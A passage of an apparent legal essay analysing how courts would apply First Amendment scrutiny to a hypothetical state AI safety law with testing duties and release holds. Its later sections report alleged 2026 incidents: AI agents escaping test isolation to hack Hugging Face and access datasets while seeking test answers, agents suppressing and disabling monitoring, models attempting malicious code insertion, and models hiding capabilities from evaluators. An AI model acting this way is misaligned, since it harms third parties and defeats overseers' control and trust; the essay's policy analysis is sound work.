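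After *McCullen*, the developer can propose an alternative that burdens substantially less speech. The state then has to show that the alternative would fail or, on the Third Circuit's reading, that it examined the alternative closely and had a good reason to reject it.

How much evidence the state needs probably depends on the duty. Securing model weights hardly burdens speech, so a court might not ask about alternatives. Testing costs money and takes time, but doesn't stop anyone from using the model. The hold is the heaviest burden because it keeps the whole model from everyone, including people who would only use it to translate text.

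The second test cuts the total delay by a third and would probably count as substantially less restrictive. Unlike under strict scrutiny, the state could still win by explaining why it rejected the idea. Perhaps its evaluators found that ten days was too short to catch models that hide what they can do. The state couldn't simply say it had hired too few evaluators to work faster. In *McCullen*, the Supreme Court said narrow tailoring is meant to prevent governments from suppressing speech for "mere convenience."

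Both sides could cite how long testing has taken in practice. Independent evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before release but now get as little as five days, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The state could argue that rushed tests are unreliable. The developer could ask why 90 days are necessary if five weeks used to be normal. With a five-week wait, the eight flagged models would be delayed by a total of 280 days instead of 720.

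The four familiar alternatives are harder to assess. They cause no delay and prevent six of the ten break-ins. Under strict scrutiny they lose because they work less well than the law, but the test in *McCullen* is whether they would "fail" to achieve the state's interests, and a judge might think that preventing six break-ins is enough. It would be strange if an alternative that lost to the law under strict scrutiny could defeat it under intermediate scrutiny. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the alternatives as failures if the two extra break-ins could do serious damage, such as shutting down a hospital.

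| | Strict scrutiny | *Ward* alone | *Ward* as read in *McCullen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must offer | A plausible measure with any smaller burden | Reasons to think much of the burden is useless | A measure with a substantially smaller burden |
| What the state must prove | No such measure works as well | The law helps, and little of its burden is useless | Such measures would fail, or it had good reason to reject them |
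| Four familiar alternatives | Lose if the state can prove its figures | Don't matter | The state must explain why they aren't enough |
| Second test within ten days | Defeats the law | Doesn't defeat the law | Defeats the law unless the state has a good reason |
| Holding the 12 models that passed | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Likely result for the original law | Fails | Survives | Depends on the state's evidence |

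### The rule redrafted as a ban on answers

Suppose the legislature drops the test and the hold, and instead forbids covered models from explaining to users how to break into computer networks. The law is now content-based, so a court would usually apply strict scrutiny.

If 1,000 people ask such questions and 990 of them are students or security workers who want to protect networks, the ban denies answers to all 1,000 to stop ten criminals. A developer could propose answering only people who prove they work in security. If that stopped the criminals equally well, the ban would fail strict scrutiny. Even under *Ward*, the state would have to explain why it was burdening so many harmless conversations.

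Salib thinks a narrower ban might survive strict scrutiny if it punished only the most dangerous outputs, such as instructions for making the nerve agent VX. But users often find ways around a model's safeguards, so he argues that an effective law needs a safety margin. It might also have to penalize instructions for making tear gas or rat poison, because a model that gives them might be easy to trick into explaining VX. He expects that courts could strike down such a margin under *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, which would leave legislatures unable to write an effective ban that would survive strict scrutiny.

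A testing duty can include a margin while restricting speech less. Evaluators can ask a model about tear gas to test how reliable its safeguards are, and the developer can still let the model answer. This advantage disappears if a bad answer triggers a hold.

Salib also argues that effective safety laws can't avoid regulating outputs, since nobody can tell whether a model is safe by inspecting its internal parameters. Under the invented statute, the state does examine outputs, but they are commands the model sends to other computers, so the state can measure their effects without judging a message to a reader. His argument is harder to answer for biological weapons, where the dangerous output is often an explanation.

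Paradis ranks the two versions the other way around. He would apply strict scrutiny to a law about the size or distribution of language models, but thinks earlier cases support bans on AI instructions for making drugs or hiring a killer. Courts have often reviewed limits on instructions under *O'Brien*, the draft card case. A legislature shouldn't rely too heavily on that practice after *Holder* and *Chiles*, which was decided after Paradis wrote.

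### Evidence about a disaster that hasn't happened

A real state wouldn't know how many attacks its law would prevent. It has to show that a catastrophe that has never happened is a real danger and, under *McCullen*, that milder measures wouldn't be enough.

A state can show the danger more easily than it can show that milder measures would fail. For the danger, *Turner* and *TikTok* let legislators act on a reasonable prediction if they have substantial evidence for it. The failure of milder measures is harder to show because nobody has tried them against a catastrophe. If a state had to wait to see whether lawsuits deterred developers, thousands of people might die before it found out.

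Governments have often waited for a disaster before regulating. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and that Congress rewrote its financial rules only after the Great Recession. They argue that waiting may not work for AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, because people might not be able to recover from the first disaster.

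If closely examining an alternative is enough under *McCullen*, the state doesn't have to wait that long. The state could also rely on *Burson* and argue that AI misuse is hard to detect, but a developer would be right to object if the state offered no evidence of this.

A legislature can address this problem by looking at smaller failures. If disclosure and the threat of lawsuits don't prevent minor incidents, it has some reason to doubt that they would prevent major ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. The report presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. SB 53 could also serve as the milder measure that a state tries first.

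### What legislators could cite in late 2026

The best evidence concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet during testing and attacked the site for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint puts the number of agents at about 700. Hugging Face found that the intruders had gained access to five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

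California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If true, this is good evidence that outsiders, and sometimes even the developer, can't easily see when a model is out of control. The allegations are unproven, so a legislature would do better to quote the company's own reports where it can. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. In October it reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

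Legislators could also cite tests in Britain in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) classified three of the summer's incidents as Level 2 on its scale for loss of control and stressed that nobody had specifically authorized the models' actions against real systems.

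A developer would have good replies. The British researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, and they weren't sure whether the agents knew their actions were real. OpenAI and Anthropic had also relaxed safeguards for their own tests. Experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). The public versions have stronger protections.

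These replies undermine some parts of the invented statute more than others. The incidents happened during testing, before any release, so they support a duty to isolate and monitor tests more than they support a hold on releases. The incidents also reveal a serious gap in the statute, which orders developers to run hacking tests but doesn't require a secure environment for them. As written, it could cause more incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

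To defend the hold, the state would have to argue that a model able to escape from a test could do similar damage for a customer if its safeguards failed. That prediction is reasonable, but harm involving five datasets falls far short of a catastrophe as the state laws define it. The incidents also provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so a state that wanted to hold models for that reason would need separate evidence.

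### Have states tried milder measures?

States have a much better record of using existing law against AI companies than Massachusetts had outside its abortion clinics before *McCullen*. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. California served the company with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, the state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

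California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by both of the OpenAI entities the state is suing, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of that size. But the state also wants the company's profits from the alleged violations and an order to change its practices. That order would resemble the injunctions Chief Justice Roberts recommended in *McCullen*, because it would apply to one company for its own conduct. If California wins, other developers will cite the case as proof that states don't need a new law.

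The state could answer with OpenAI's own defense. Boone reported that a company spokesperson complained the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. If every lab has the problem, a state has a good reason to write a general rule instead of suing labs one at a time after each incident.

Experience with disclosure also helps the state. Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Pho (2026) wrote in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the first of the summer's hacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that even OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the attack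 on Hugging Face. A developer could reply that this shows a need for better disclosure rules, which would still be milder than holding models back.

The evidence on voluntary action is mixed. In August, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it worked on security, which shows that a company will sometimes hold back a model without a legal order. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. If the group is right, a state could cite the missing assessments as a failure of both voluntary promises and SB 53.

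Legislators may find more evidence in the incident reports that companies file under SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), state officials may share these reports with the legislature, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. That makes them awkward to use in court. Another law firm, McGuireWoods (2025), notes that California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized summaries every year from 2027, and legislators could cite those openly.

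### Would a state receive the deference that Congress received?

In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court deferred both to Congress's predictions and to the federal government's judgment on national security.

A state can fairly ask courts to defer to its predictions, because its legislators, like Congress, have to act before all the evidence is available. Judge Clay cited *Turner* when he voted to uphold Ohio's social media law, and the Supreme Court deferred to a city in *Ward*. But in *McCullen* the Court gave Massachusetts little deference on whether milder measures would work, even though its legislators had heard from the police and the attorney general. A state can therefore expect more deference to its claim that AI is dangerous than to its claim that only a hold would be enough.

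A state would find it much harder to get the extra deference on national security. It could try to get some by relying on federal agencies' assessments of the danger. It could also describe its goal as protecting residents from crime and accidents, which is a normal job for a state, but then it would be asking for the ordinary deference that Massachusetts sought.

California has some knowledge that Congress may lack. Its investigators have questioned OpenAI, and under SB 53 its officials receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. A court might respect a prediction based on that information if the state could put enough of it on the public record. In *TikTok*, Justice Gorsuch thought the Court should not consider the government's secret evidence.

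The first state to require a hold would also have to explain why no other state had one, since being the only state with such a law counted against Massachusetts in *McCullen*. A legislature could prepare by studying how California, New York and Illinois handle the same danger and recording why it thinks their rules are too weak. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027, so at the end of 2026 the legislature would have only California's experience to study.
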